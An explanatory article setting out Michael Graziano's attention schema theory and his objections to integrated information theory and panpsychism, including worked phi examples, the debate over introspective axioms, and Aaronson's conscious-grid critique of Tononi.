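# Michael Graziano's critique of integrated information theory and panpsychism

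## What do Graziano, integrated information theory and panpsychism each say consciousness is?

In 2011 Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, and Sabine Kastner proposed the attention schema theory (AST), an account of why people believe they have conscious experience. Graziano has since persistently criticized integrated information theory (IIT) and panpsychism. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced IIT in 2004. Its central claim is that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of integrated cause-effect structure in a physical system. Panpsychism is the philosophical view that consciousness is a fundamental and widespread feature of the physical world.

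All three concern phenomenal experience, which is what it feels like to see, hear or think something, as distinct from processing the information. A camera with the right software can detect an apple and name its colour, but a person looking at the same apple will usually insist that the red also looks a certain way to them. The philosopher David Chalmers called the difficulty of explaining how brain activity gives rise to this experience the "hard problem" of consciousness. Tononi and the panpsychists take the experience as given and ask what in nature it is, whereas Graziano asks why people insist they have it.

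### Attention schema theory

In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano imagines a man named Bob who looks at an apple and makes two remarks about it. The first, that there is a red apple in front of him, has an explanation few neuroscientists would dispute. Light bounces off the apple into Bob's eyes, and his visual system turns it into a pattern of neural activity that represents something round and red in a particular place. Graziano calls such a pattern a model. It feeds the networks that handle concepts, and those feed the networks that control speech. The model is automatic, so Bob cannot decide to see a banana instead. It is also simplified, because the eyes and brain compress the complicated spectrum of light the apple reflects into a single quality, red.

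Bob's second remark is that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano argues that this remark, like the first, needs a source in the brain. Bob cannot say or even think that he has an experience unless his brain contains that information, and his model of the apple contains information only about the apple. People can make the first kind of remark without the second. Those with blindsight, a condition that can follow brain damage, can make correct claims about things in front of them while reporting no visual experience. So Bob must have a second model, one that describes something about Bob himself.

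Graziano's candidate for that subject is attention. In neuroscience, attention is the physical process that strengthens some signals in a brain or machine over others, so that the system processes the stronger ones more deeply. When Bob attends to the apple, its signals become stronger than those for the table and have more effect on what he remembers, says and does. Because attention is a physical process that acts on neurons, a brain could detect it and build a model of it. Attention also resembles, in outline, what people say about experience, which seems to take hold of a thing and make it vivid. And it rises and falls with their reports. For example, a driver who never saw the road sign almost certainly paid it no attention. But in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (2019), Graziano notes that experimenters have found attention without reported awareness, though only in extreme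 conditions such as brain damage or barely visible stimuli. He thinks nobody has convincingly shown reported awareness without attention.

Attention schema theory (AST) is the hypothesis that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, and uses it to control that attention. With a model of an apple and an attention schema, Bob's brain contains the information that there is an apple and that he has some kind of mental hold on it. He reports that mental hold as an experience.

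Graziano explains why a model of competing neurons can sound so unlike neurons by comparing it to the body schema, the rough model of the body that the brain uses to steer it. With your eyes closed, you can give the length of your right arm, say that it bends in the middle, and tell whether it is up or down, but you can't count its muscles or trace its blood vessels, because the model leaves out anatomy that steering doesn't require. The model can also be wrong. It often persists after an amputation, and the patient feels a phantom limb. It is still called a model of the arm because it tracks the real arm nearly all the time.

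The 2019 paper applies the same treatment to attention. It starts with a textbook description of how attention works, then removes the neurons, synapses, brain regions and any other details a brain doesn't need to know. The remaining description is of something inside me, with no evident substance, that can focus on an apple or the thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and enable me to act on it. This is very close to how people describe consciousness.

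The philosopher François Kammerer asked why, if the model merely omits the physical details, people feel so sure that consciousness is non-physical, rather than feeling that its weight and texture are just unknown. Graziano compares this to feeling a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the tap contains nothing about taste, and people don't wonder what the tap tastes like, because taste is irrelevant to touch. Physical dimensions are irrelevant in the same way to the "thing" that the attention schema depicts.

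AST belongs to a family of views that philosophers call illusionism, whose best-known defender was Daniel Dennett. Illusionists hold that consciousness is not what it seems to be on introspection, so science should explain why it seems that way. Graziano agrees with this view but prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion," because people who hear that consciousness is an illusion tend to conclude that there is nothing there. A caricature, he argues, distorts a real subject and can still be useful. In AST, that subject is attention. He compares Bob's account of his experience to a photograph of a house that has been photocopied too many times. The copy shows a flat, three-inch house with smudged edges, which doesn't exist, but the original photograph was of a real house. Graziano also considers a stronger illusionism, in which the model depicts nothing at all, and finds it unlikely that evolution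 would have spent energy on such a model.

Graziano's emphasis varies on whether experience itself is real. Prospect's *How Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano uncovers the magic of the human consciousness* (2020), an interview about his 2019 book, presents awareness as certainly real and only some of its apparent properties as unreal. In the 2019 paper, he treats AST as an engineering explanation of how a machine comes to make claims about itself, and he thinks the question of whether experience is real or illusory has no meaningful answer within the theory.

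### Integrated information theory

In *Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Tononi and Melanie Boly argue that the existence of one's own experience is immediate and beyond refutation, so a theory should start with experience and move from there to the physical world. Graziano thinks this trusts introspection too far. Tononi and Boly first list the properties they take to be true of every conceivable experience, which they call axioms. Each axiom yields a postulate, a requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious. The current version, set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), starts with existence and adds five properties.

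| Property | Every experience... | So the physical system must... |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | have cause-effect power: it can make a difference and undergo one |
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | have that power over itself |
| Information | is this specific one | be in a specific state and pick out a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | is one whole | do so as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts |
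| Exclusion | is this whole, neither less nor more | do so as one definite set of units |
| Composition | has structure | contain subsets whose causes and effects overlap |

Tononi and Boly illustrate the list with a bedroom. A person looking at the room sees its left and right sides together in one experience, which is integration. The experience also has a border, which is exclusion. It includes the whole visual field but not what lies behind the person's head.

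*Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) defines integrated information, the quantity integrated information theory is named after, by comparing how a system specifies its state as a whole with how it does so after being cut into independent parts.

Call the units A and B. Each is either on or off, and at every tick each copies what the other was a moment ago. Suppose A is on and B is off. At the next tick A will be off and B on, with probability 1. Now cut the wire from A to B and let chance supply the missing signal. B's next state becomes a coin flip, so the probability of the same outcome drops to 1/2. In the measure that Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, work out, the loss from a cut is

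p × log₂(p ÷ p after the cut)

which here comes to 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1. The same cut weakens the link between the present state and its past cause by the same amount, and cutting the other wire does equal damage. There is no free way to separate A from B, so the pair is integrated.

If A instead ignores B and keeps its own state, while B goes on copying A, then B no longer influences A. A cut in that direction removes nothing, so the probability stays at 1 and the loss is log₂(1) = 0. The cut with the smallest loss determines phi, so this system scores zero even though A still controls B completely. According to a theorem in *PyPhi* (2017), the paper on the software that researchers use for these calculations, a system's phi in an earlier version of IIT is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries.

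For larger systems, Marshall and colleagues consider every possible division into parts. To find the weakest link, they compare the loss from each cut with the largest loss that cut could have caused, which corrects for the number of connections it severs. The loss at the weakest link is the system's integrated information, φs or "small phi". The units' reliability matters as well as their wiring. In one example, four reliable units together specify their next state with an information score of 4, measured against chance. If one unit misfires 40 per cent of the time, the score falls to just under 2.

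In a camera's sensor, by contrast, the light detectors don't exchange signals, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* points out. The picture is informative to whoever looks at it, but the array as a whole has a phi of zero.

Under IIT's exclusion rule, when several candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. If a third unit, C, has a weak two-way connection to the copying pair, the trio may have some integrated information, but cutting C off changes little, so the trio scores below the pair. A by itself scores zero because it has no influence on its own next state. The pair is therefore conscious, and the trio has no experience of its own, not even a dimmer one. Marshall and colleagues then repeat the search among the remaining units, and if two overlapping candidates tie for the highest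 score, both are excluded. The same comparison determines the scale of description, including whether the relevant units are single neurons or groups of them, and the relevant length of time.

Tononi and Boly expect the set of units with the highest φs in a human brain to lie mainly in the rear and central parts of the cortex. On this account, neither the whole brain nor the whole body is a subject of experience, though both are well organised. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that the set with the highest φs can change from moment to moment as activity in the system changes. They call exclusion a reasonable assumption that introspection does not make obvious, whereas Tononi and Boly hold that anyone can verify it by introspection.

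Small phi identifies the conscious system, and a second quantity, Φ or "big Phi", measures its amount of consciousness. Calculating Φ requires examining the causes and effects of every subset of units in that system, plus every overlap among those causes and effects. Two units have at most three subsets and seven overlaps. With ten units, there can be up to 1,023 subsets, and the maximum number of overlaps is 308 digits long. Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system, which is unsurprising given the size of the calculation.

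IIT's proponents call this web of causes, effects and overlaps a cause-effect structure, and they hold that an experience is identical to such a structure. The amount of experience depends on Φ, and what it is like depends on the structure's shape. A grid of units with two-way connections yields overlaps arranged like the regions of a visual scene, and Tononi's group thinks this is why seeing feels spread out in space. The group attributes the feeling of time passing to a chain of one-way connections. Under IIT, if Bob's cortex has the right structure, he experiences the apple whether or not his brain models its own attention, and whether or not he ever mentions it.

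Researchers working from IIT have also produced a practical test for consciousness. They deliver a magnetic pulse to the brain and record the electrical response. The response stays local and stereotyped in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, but in waking people it spreads widely and varies from place to place. Barrett and colleagues think other theories can accommodate these results too, but find it hard to imagine anyone devising the test without some version of IIT.

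### Panpsychism

Panpsychism is a philosophical position, not a scientific theory. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, defines it as the view that every physical thing either is conscious as a whole, consists of parts that are all conscious, or forms part of a greater conscious whole. A person, or some region of a person's brain, is conscious as a whole, and most panpsychists think the same is true of fundamental particles such as quarks. A chair may fit the definition only because its particles are conscious, in which case the chair itself has no experience. Panpsychists who think quarks are conscious attribute only some form of experience to them, presumably a very simple one, and not thoughts or self-awareness.

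The version of panpsychism that philosophers now take most seriously starts from Bertrand Russell's 1927 observation that physics describes how things relate to each other but not what they are in themselves. It describes an electron's charge, for example, by how the electron attracts and repels other particles. Yet relations seem to require things that are related. Experience seems to be the one thing whose inner nature people know, because anyone who feels a pain knows what it is like. Russellian panpsychists infer that experience could be the inner nature of everything physics describes. Russell himself concluded instead that the inner nature of matter is neither mental nor physical.

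Mørch explains the appeal of Russellian panpsychism by comparing it with two older positions, physicalism and dualism. Physicalists hold that experience is, or consists of, physical properties, but no list of physical facts seems to entail that anyone feels anything. Dualists hold that experience is non-physical and linked to the brain by extra laws of nature, but they struggle to explain how it could move a muscle if every physical event that has a cause already has a sufficient physical one. Russellian panpsychists do not try to derive experience from physics. They hold that experience is what makes physical causes produce their effects, so it does not need to act on matter from outside, and the equations of physics stay the same. Panpsychists who combine their view with ordinary physicalism or dualism give up this advantage.

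A Russellian panpsychist, then, would say that Bob's experience of red is a direct sample of what part of the physical world is like in itself, whereas Graziano would say that Bob is describing a rough sketch of a process in his cortex.

### Where Graziano makes the critique

- 2016: In *Most Popular Theories of Consciousness Are Worse Than Wrong* (2016), an essay for The Atlantic, Graziano likens many theories of consciousness to the medieval doctrine of phlegm, which flattered intuition and explained nothing. A blog summary from the same month, Conscious Entities' *phlegm theory* (2016), lists integrated information among the targets, along with the idea that dim sparks of awareness are everywhere.
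- 2018: In a handbook chapter on AST, Graziano asks why integrated information should lead a system to report an experience, and proposes adding an attention schema.
- 2019: The book *Rethinking Consciousness* brings the argument to general readers. Behavioral Scientist's *Rethinking Consciousness*, an interview feature, compares the theories he objects to with a magician who points to a hat, pulls out a rabbit and never explains the trick.
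- 2022: Graziano's commentary *Consciousness is already solved* (2022), in the journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences, supports an attack on IIT by Merker and colleagues.
- 2022: Schurger and Graziano (2022), in *Consciousness explained or described?*, argue that IIT offers a law connecting phi with experience and no explanation of why the law holds.
- 2024: The eNeuro paper with Bob and the apple asks how an experience, once produced, could affect neurons so that people can report it. Graziano also sketches an illusionist version of IIT there.

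## Why does Graziano say that integrated information theory mistakes an intuition for a real property?

In his 2016 Atlantic essay, Graziano complains that the neuroscience of consciousness is full of "phlegm theories," including some that are "deep and subtle." He is comparing them to the medieval belief that laziness came from a build-up of phlegm, one of the four fluids that physicians thought governed the body. That explanation feels right because phlegm and lazy people are both heavy and slow, but it doesn't show how the fluid slows anyone down.

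One of his examples is the once popular idea that consciousness arises when neurons fire together about 40 times a second. As Conscious Entities explains, synchronised firing might help the brain combine signals from different senses, but nobody said why firing at 40 hertz should produce a feeling when firing at 30 or 50 doesn't. Graziano has the same complaint about integrated information, which is that there is no reason given why bringing information together should produce a feeling. This remains unexplained even though consciousness probably does require a brain to bring a lot of information together, and even though it is easy to imagine a computer growing larger and more complex until it wakes up.

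IIT is far more precise than the doctrine of phlegm. Its developers can calculate phi for a pair of copying units and show why one-way wiring has a phi of zero, and their work led to the magnetic-pulse test for consciousness. Schurger and Graziano reply that a test can be very accurate without detecting consciousness itself. No reported brain injury has removed a person's experience and left every other function intact. Brain damage tends to harm perception and experience together, so the test could track perception, for example, and still be right nearly every time.

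Graziano seems gentler toward IIT in *Rethinking Consciousness*. A LessWrong reviewer, in *Book review* (2020), remembers the book's discussion of IIT as "scrupulously non-confrontational." The reviewer recalls Graziano observing that the brain's global workspace, a network that broadcasts selected information to the rest of the brain, integrates enough information to be conscious under IIT. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *Review of Rethinking Consciousness* (2019), also lists integrated information among the ideas that AST builds on.

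Blackmore notices a tension in the book that also affects the phlegm charge. Graziano faults global workspace theory, the view that information becomes conscious by entering the global workspace, for not explaining how the information gets conscious experience "attached to it." She finds this confusing, because on an illusionist theory there is nothing to attach. Similarly, he faults IIT for not explaining how integration produces a feeling, although he doesn't think anyone needs to explain that. He can hold both views if he means that people who believe in such a feeling need to explain it and haven't. But a missing explanation wouldn't show that they are wrong to believe in it, so he needs another argument to show that.

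### The argument from inaccurate models

Graziano gives that argument in *Consciousness is already solved*, his 2022 commentary on IIT. Spelled out in steps, it runs:

1. People can believe or claim something only if their brains contain information that represents it, in a form that affects the networks responsible for believing and claiming. (Graziano's Principle 1.)
2. People believe and claim that they have conscious experience.
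3. So their brains contain information that describes them as having it.
4. The brain's models are never fully accurate. (Graziano's Principle 2.)
5. So if the description depicts something real, the real thing differs from the description.
6. So scientists need not find anything that has exactly the properties people report, such as unity and richness.

His main example of an inaccurate model is colour. Seeing an apple as simply red is useful, but a physicist who examined its skin would find no simple quality of redness, only a complicated spectrum of reflected light. He also compares the brain's description of experience to a police sketch. Officers who have a pencil drawing of a suspect search for the man it depicts, not for a man made of grey lines.

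Graziano thinks proponents of integrated information theory mistake an intuition about experience for a real property. They list the properties that experience seems to have, then look for something physical with the same properties. He also accuses them of ignoring his Principle 1. The observable facts are that people believe they are conscious and say so, and he argues that adding a real feeling doesn't help explain either.

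The first three steps are hard to dispute. Tononi could accept that Bob needs information about his experience to talk about it. The step that relies on the model's inaccuracy is weaker, because a model can leave out a lot and still get some things right. The body schema contains no muscles, but it correctly represents the arm as bending in the middle. If a police sketch shows a scar, officers look for a man with a scar. Principle 2 doesn't settle whether unity belongs to the thing being modeled, like the scar, or only to the model, like the sketch's pencil lines. Graziano concludes only that scientists have no obligation to look for something unified, so proponents of IIT can answer that they are still free to look.

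Graziano relies on the sketch being partly right too. In *Consciousness and the attention schema* (2020), he identifies attention as what the sketch depicts, partly because attention resembles what people report, and partly because attention and reported awareness nearly always rise and fall together. That correlation is a useful check that doesn't depend on trusting introspection about what experience is like. IIT's supporters can offer a similar correlation, since the brain's response to the magnetic pulse changes between waking and deep sleep. However, that test measures the complexity of the response, not phi.

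Principle 2 is also harder to support for experience than for arms and apples. We know that the brain simplifies colour because we can measure the reflected light and compare it with what people see, and we know that the body schema makes mistakes because we can look at the arm. Nobody can compare an experience with the brain's description of it, so Graziano has to generalise from models of other things. The generalisation works only if people know about their experience through a model, as they know about an apple, and his opponents deny that they do.

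Conscious Entities raises a difficulty for the 2016 essay: you can easily be mistaken about what you are experiencing, but it is much harder to doubt that you are experiencing something. A commenter there, Tom Clark, adds that if the world only seems to appear to us in qualities such as red, that seeming is already an appearance. Clark argues that if Graziano can explain the seeming, he will have explained experience rather than eliminated it.

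### How much does introspection establish?

For Tononi and Boly, each of us knows through experience that anything exists, and we infer the physical world from it. They think a theory that treats experience as one more object for the brain to model gets this order backwards. Boly (2026) argues in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* that consciousness and cognition require different types of explanation. On this view, a complete account of how Bob comes to believe and say things about the apple would belong to the science of cognition, and we should not expect it to explain what seeing the apple is like.

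This reply defends the claim that experience exists. IIT also depends on the claims that every experience is specific, unified, bounded and structured, which are much easier to question. In 2018 the philosopher Tim Bayne argued that several of IIT's axioms are not self-evident, and that the self-evident ones are too weak to constrain a theory. For instance, it is hard to deny that each experience is the particular experience it is, but each pebble is also the particular pebble it is. The claim that every experience has a definite border is more substantial, but introspection makes it much less obvious. These objections don't require illusionism, since someone can be certain that experience is real, doubt that introspection reveals its essential properties, and reject both IIT's method and Graziano's theory.

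Schurger and Graziano argue that when people look inward, they have access to the contents of consciousness but not to consciousness itself, which may be where the axioms go wrong. Bob can describe the apple, the table and how they fit together in one scene, but he can't observe what made any of it conscious. So when he reports that his consciousness is unified, he may be judging only that the scene is unified. They mention Bálint's syndrome, a condition caused by brain damage in which people typically see only one object at a time. A patient might deny that their consciousness is unified, and we would have no reason to think they were unconscious. Schurger and Graziano don't know of anyone who has asked such patients, so for now this is a suggestion and not evidence against the axiom.

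In the opening chapter of *Rethinking Consciousness*, Graziano draws a similar distinction using a bucket that holds ten thousand things. He writes that a person could make a complicated list of the contents, but could also ask what the bucket itself is made of.

### "I know I feel it because I feel it"

People who hear Graziano's argument often reply that they know they have a feeling because they can feel it right now. In *Consciousness is already solved*, he calls this a tautology, equivalent to saying that it's true because it's true. When you ask yourself whether you have an experience, he argues, your brain consults the information it has and answers yes. If you ask again, it consults the same information, so the second answer doesn't independently confirm the first. Schurger and Graziano make the same charge against Tononi's claim that his own experience is the one thing he knows for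 certain.

Graziano also doesn't think that the strength of the conviction makes it more likely to be true. In the opening chapter of his book, he describes a plush elephant that he taught himself to ventriloquise for his three-year-old son. Even with a mediocre performer, the puppet seems to come alive and have a mind of its own. Graziano attributes this to the brain, which automatically builds models of minds and projects them onto other people, pets and sometimes toys. He suspects that our conviction about our own consciousness has the same source.

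The charge of circularity is fair if "I feel it" is meant to persuade someone who doubts that there is a feeling. But IIT uses it as an axiom, and every theory has to start somewhere. The elephant puppet example also leaves a gap that Descartes would have recognised. The puppet has no mind, but it seems to have one to the boy who is watching. If my own mind only seems to be there, it isn't clear to whom it seems so.

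Graziano's claim that information "fully explains" the belief also needs support. Bob believes in the apple because his brain contains information about it, but the apple is also part of the explanation, since light from the apple put the information there. Perhaps Bob's experience likewise produced his information about experience. Graziano answers that nobody has described how experience could do this.

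### Arrow A and Arrow B

Suppose that Bob's brain really does produce a feeling when he looks at the apple. In his 2024 paper, Graziano argues that a theory must then explain two things. The first, Arrow A, is how the activity of neurons produces the feeling. Most theories concentrate on this. The second, Arrow B, is how the feeling changes the activity of neurons so that Bob can think about the feeling and report it. Bob's mouth moves because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of activity in his speech networks. If the feeling never affects that activity, it isn't the reason he says that he has one.

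Arrow B would require neurons that detect feeling as the eye's rods and cones detect light. They would have to respond to the feeling itself, not just to electric fields or to the degree of integration that supposedly causes the feeling. Graziano calls these imaginary cells "consciousness Geiger counters" and thinks they sound like pseudoscience.

Graziano argues that being conscious wouldn't be enough to explain why Bob claims to be conscious, because a brain can have a property that its owner doesn't know about or report. Graziano's example is blood flow, which forms an intricate pattern in Bob's brain that changes from moment to moment. The pattern is physical, so neurons could in principle monitor it. Yet Bob can't look inward and describe it, because his brain either builds no model of the pattern or keeps the model out of reach of his thoughts.

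Graziano concludes that IIT has an Arrow A but no Arrow B, and he classes it as a "magical mind" theory. This description doesn't quite fit. According to IIT, the experience is identical to the cause-effect structure, just as water is identical to H₂O, rather than a feeling the brain gives off after integrating information. If this identity is correct, there is no separate feeling for special neurons to detect.

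Schurger and Graziano anticipate this answer. They argue that scientists could establish that water is H₂O because anyone can examine water, but nobody can observe consciousness from the outside. IIT's proponents therefore have to support their identity claim by relying on introspection to identify the properties of consciousness, and those properties are already in dispute in the debate over the axioms.

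A more modest version of Arrow B also remains. If an experience is a physical structure in the brain, its presence alone doesn't explain why Bob can report it, and the same is true of blood flow. IIT's proponents still need to say how information about the structure reaches his speech networks. Graziano sketches one way, which he calls i-IIT. The brain would monitor its own level of integration and build a simplified model of it, and Bob would describe the model's contents as experience. Integrated information without the model would have no connection to consciousness. Graziano admits that nobody knows whether neurons can detect integration, or what use the model would be. He also doubts that IIT's proponents would accept the change, because it removes the magical element that, in his view, makes their theory intuitively comfortable.

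Graziano thinks that even a successful Arrow B wouldn't make introspection trustworthy. Bob's knowledge of the feeling would still come from a model, which could differ from the feeling as much as a paper map differs from New York. But a good map of New York accurately shows which streets cross, so we still have to ask which features of the feeling the brain's model represents accurately.

Tony Cheng, a philosopher at National Chengchi University in Taipei, objects to the choice that Graziano offers between his own kind of theory and magic. Graziano argues in *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (2022) that typical accounts suffer from "hidden mysticism." Cheng's counterexample is Ned Block's proposal that people experience more than they attend to. For example, someone who glances at a grid of letters might see all of them but attend to only a few. Block's proposal is not mystical,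 and if he is right, Graziano's attention schema theory (AST) is wrong. Block still has to explain how the unattended part of the experience could affect what people say.

### Does Graziano change the subject?

Many critics think that Graziano explains why people claim to be conscious but not consciousness itself. Kastrup (2019) argues in *The desperate art of obfuscation* that AST presupposes experience. He writes that building a machine that models its own mind is an engineering problem, which Pentti Haikonen at Nokia Research had already tackled by 2003. Graziano lists five commentaries from 2020 that make a similar objection, including one by the philosopher David Rosenthal. Graziano replies that these critics confuse having something with thinking you have it. Even if a brain had a real consciousness, it would think so because of the information it contained, so someone has to explain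 that information in any case.

Schurger and Graziano concede that if "consciousness" means the felt qualities of experience, critics are correct that AST doesn't explain it. They use a story to defend changing the question. Ancient scholars have many ideas about how the sun's fire goes out in the west each evening and lights again in the east each morning. One of them, Jake, says that the fire never goes out, and that at night the earth stands between them and the sun. The others could accuse him of cheating, because he has denied the thing they wanted explained. But Jake is right, and astronomy can make progress only if people are willing to compare his answer with theirs.

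The story shows that replacing a question can be good science. But Jake's theory also explains the fact that it gets dark every evening, which none of the scholars could doubt. The fire going out was just their interpretation of the darkness. Graziano thinks that experience, as people describe it, is like the fire going out, an interpretation that a better theory can discard. Tononi and Kastrup think experience is like the darkness, so a theory that leaves it out has left out the evidence. The story doesn't show which comparison is right, and a reader can feel strongly drawn to both views. The *Book review* on LessWrong concludes that Graziano's answers must be correct but still calls them "annoying and deeply unsatisfying."

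Graziano has to assume that people know about their experience only in the way they know about their arms, through information that the brain has put together and may have got wrong, and that once we have explained everything people believe and say about experience, there is nothing left to explain. Neither assumption follows from the facts about colour and blood flow. Tononi and his colleagues have to assume that people can know their experience without relying on a model, and that their written descriptions of it are accurate. The second assumption is awkward for them because neurons moved Tononi's fingers when he wrote his axioms. Even if he knows his experience directly, he still has to explain how those neurons produced an accurate description of it.

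## Why does Graziano reject panpsychism, and does integrated information theory imply it?

Graziano rejects panpsychism because he thinks it explains nothing, can't be tested, and makes the word "consciousness" meaningless. He also thinks integrated information theory (IIT) leads to it.

### Graziano's objections

One target of the 2016 Atlantic essay is panpsychism, the idea that faint awareness exists everywhere and becomes stronger when linked together. Conscious Entities summarises the essay as calling this an even worse case of phlegm than integrated information. Saying that a brain feels things because its particles already felt a little leaves the particles' feeling unexplained.

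A panpsychist can answer that explanations have to stop somewhere, since physicists don't explain why electrons have charge. *Panpsychism again?* (2021), a critical post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes a defender who calls consciousness as basic as mass and charge. But physicists have laws for how charges add up, and panpsychists have nothing similar for experiences. William James illustrated the gap with twelve men who each think hard about one word of a sentence. However closely they stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. It is just as unclear how the experiences of countless particles could add up to Bob's single experience of an apple, which philosophers call the combination problem.

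Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch are dissatisfied with panpsychism, though they are more sympathetic to it than Graziano is. In *Consciousness* (2014), they agree with panpsychists that consciousness is a fundamental property. But in the 2015 journal version, they call panpsychism "singularly barren" because it offers no laws explaining how a mind is organised.

In his 2024 paper, Graziano objects that no one can test the claim that everything is conscious. Schurger and Graziano contrast consciousness with inertia, which anyone can check by pushing an object. Pushing a sea slug doesn't reveal whether it feels anything. The lack of a test is a good reason for scientists not to build on panpsychism, but a weaker reason to think it false, because no experiment could show that a quark feels nothing either. Physicalists, dualists and panpsychists all expect quarks to behave in exactly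 the same way, so people have to choose between these views on other grounds.

Graziano's third complaint is that if everything is conscious, calling a brain conscious doesn't distinguish it from anything. Most panpsychists don't claim that everything is conscious. The philosopher Philip Goff told Gareth Cook in a Scientific American interview that only the fundamental constituents of reality need to be. Even a property that everything has can distinguish things if they have it in different amounts. Every object has a temperature, but it is still useful to know that a stove is hot. Panpsychists have no comparable measure of consciousness, though IIT's proponents hope phi will provide one.

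Graziano also suspects that many scholars are drawn to panpsychism for spiritual or religious reasons, or because they wish it were true. He calls consciousness studies a "Trojan horse" for spiritualism in professional science. He offers no evidence for this, although Tononi and Koch open their discussion of panpsychism with Saint Francis, who praised animals, flowers and stones as if they had souls. Even if Graziano is right about people's motives, that wouldn't show that panpsychism is false.

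### Are rocks conscious under integrated information theory?

Schurger and Graziano write that IIT "openly embraces" panpsychism, so rocks, trees and the solar system may have a degree of consciousness. In 2024 Graziano writes more carefully that everything is conscious according to some interpretations of IIT.

IIT's proponents have encouraged the reading that the theory implies panpsychism. *Consciousness: individuated information in action* quotes Tononi's 2008 statement that a binary photodiode, a light detector that is either on or off, "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness." According to *Problems with theories that equate consciousness with information or information processing*, Koch later invoked panpsychism and accepted that consciousness must be everywhere because integrated information is.

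By 2014, Tononi and Koch were denying that everything is conscious, and they gave heaps of sand and groups of people as exceptions. They rely on IIT's exclusion rule, under which only the highest-scoring of several overlapping systems is conscious. When two people talk, they affect each other, so the pair has some integrated information. But each brain has far more by itself, so each person has an experience and the pair doesn't. In Tononi and Koch's numerical example, five small networks each have a phi of 0.19 and together form a larger network with a phi of 0.03, so only the small networks are conscious.

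Schurger and Graziano are wrong about the solar system. It contains human brains, so under this rule, no human being would be conscious if the solar system were conscious as a whole. Anyone who accepts IIT and believes that people are conscious therefore has to conclude that the solar system is not.

Rocks are harder to rule out as conscious. Tononi and Koch say that a grain of sand has no experience, and that piling up grains with a phi of zero can't create any. But they assume the zero "for the sake of the argument," and nobody has calculated phi for a real grain. Its atoms interact, so some of them might form a system with a phi above zero. *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics* concludes that if every local peak of integrated information is conscious, there must be "germs" of consciousness throughout the universe. The paper accepts that this is a form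 of panpsychism but doesn't count it against IIT, arguing that a theory should be judged by how well it describes human consciousness.

Denying that a heap of sand is conscious doesn't separate IIT from panpsychism, because Goff could deny this too. Panpsychism depends on whether the heap's smallest parts are conscious. IIT's rules don't guarantee that they are, since a unit that has no influence on its own next state scores zero by itself. So IIT doesn't imply panpsychism, but panpsychism could still be true under IIT if the simplest pieces of matter all score above zero.

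IIT attributes consciousness to some very simple devices. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out an earlier version of the theory, describes a "minimally conscious" photodiode with two parts, a detector and a memory. The detector has two light inputs and one from the memory, and it switches on when at least two of the three are active. It then switches on the memory, which signals back to the detector, so one light input is enough next time. Each part affects the other, so the device is integrated. Tononi and Koch think its whole experience would be a distinction between "this" and "not this," with no colours, shapes or thoughts. They compare it to matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat.

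### Aaronson and Tononi on the conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for simple systems with a very high phi. In his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, he argued that under IIT a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be far more conscious than a person if it were large enough. Tononi sent him a 14-page reply that accepted this kind of result and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is a component that switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

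In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson explains that the grid's phi grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates. If a million gates are arranged in a thousand rows of a thousand, cutting the grid down the middle severs about a thousand connections. Cutting a line of the same gates in half severs only one. Because phi depends on where the system is most weakly connected, the line's phi stays tiny however long it gets. On Aaronson's reading of IIT, the grid is therefore conscious and the line isn't.

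Aaronson thinks a theory with this result must be about something other than consciousness. He compares it to a new thermometer that reads boiling water as colder than ice. The modern definition of heat is far from intuitive, but physicists could accept it only because it correctly made boiling water hotter than ice. He argues that we likewise know what "conscious" means partly through clear cases, such as that people are conscious and that walls and Microsoft Word are not.

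Tononi replied that common sense once made people equally sure that the sun goes around the earth, and that a theory should be tested against facts. His main example was the cerebellum, a part of the brain with about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT can explain this, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. But Aaronson asked how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no separate experience, unknown to the person who does the talking. If we can use common sense to rule that out, we can also use it to rule out that the grid is conscious.

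Matt, a commenter on Aaronson's post, pointed out that the cerebellum can still be a fair test of IIT. The theory implies that certain parts of the brain contribute to the experience a person reports, and we can check this against the effects of brain damage. This is a good defence of the evidence, but such evidence only helps us work out which parts of the brain belong to a consciousness we already know about. It can't show that a grid that makes no reports and shows no intelligent behaviour is conscious because its phi is high.

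Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid more plausible. When you look at a blank wall, you are immediately aware of many locations and of how close together they are. He argued that a physical structure must underlie this experience, and that a grid has the right kind of structure. Aaronson answered that a rope also seems to have points in a definite order, yet IIT denies consciousness to a line of gates. He joked that seeing a wall feels like something but being a wall doesn't, and later apologised if this had seemed to suggest that Tononi would confuse the two.

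Graziano would reject the idea that the grid is conscious for a different reason. The grid contains no information describing itself as conscious, so there is no claim of experience to explain. Aaronson's objection relies on ordinary judgements about clear cases. It is useful to people who think experience is real, but awkward for Graziano because he distrusts our intuitions about consciousness.

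### Can anyone test integrated information theory?

In 2025 a large group of researchers argued in a Nature Neuroscience comment that IIT's core claims are untestable. One of Tononi and Koch's own examples illustrates the problem. For any network with feedback, engineers could in principle build one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited number of steps. The second network would need many more units, and its phi would be zero. IIT implies that only the first could be conscious, but nobody could tell them apart by asking them questions.

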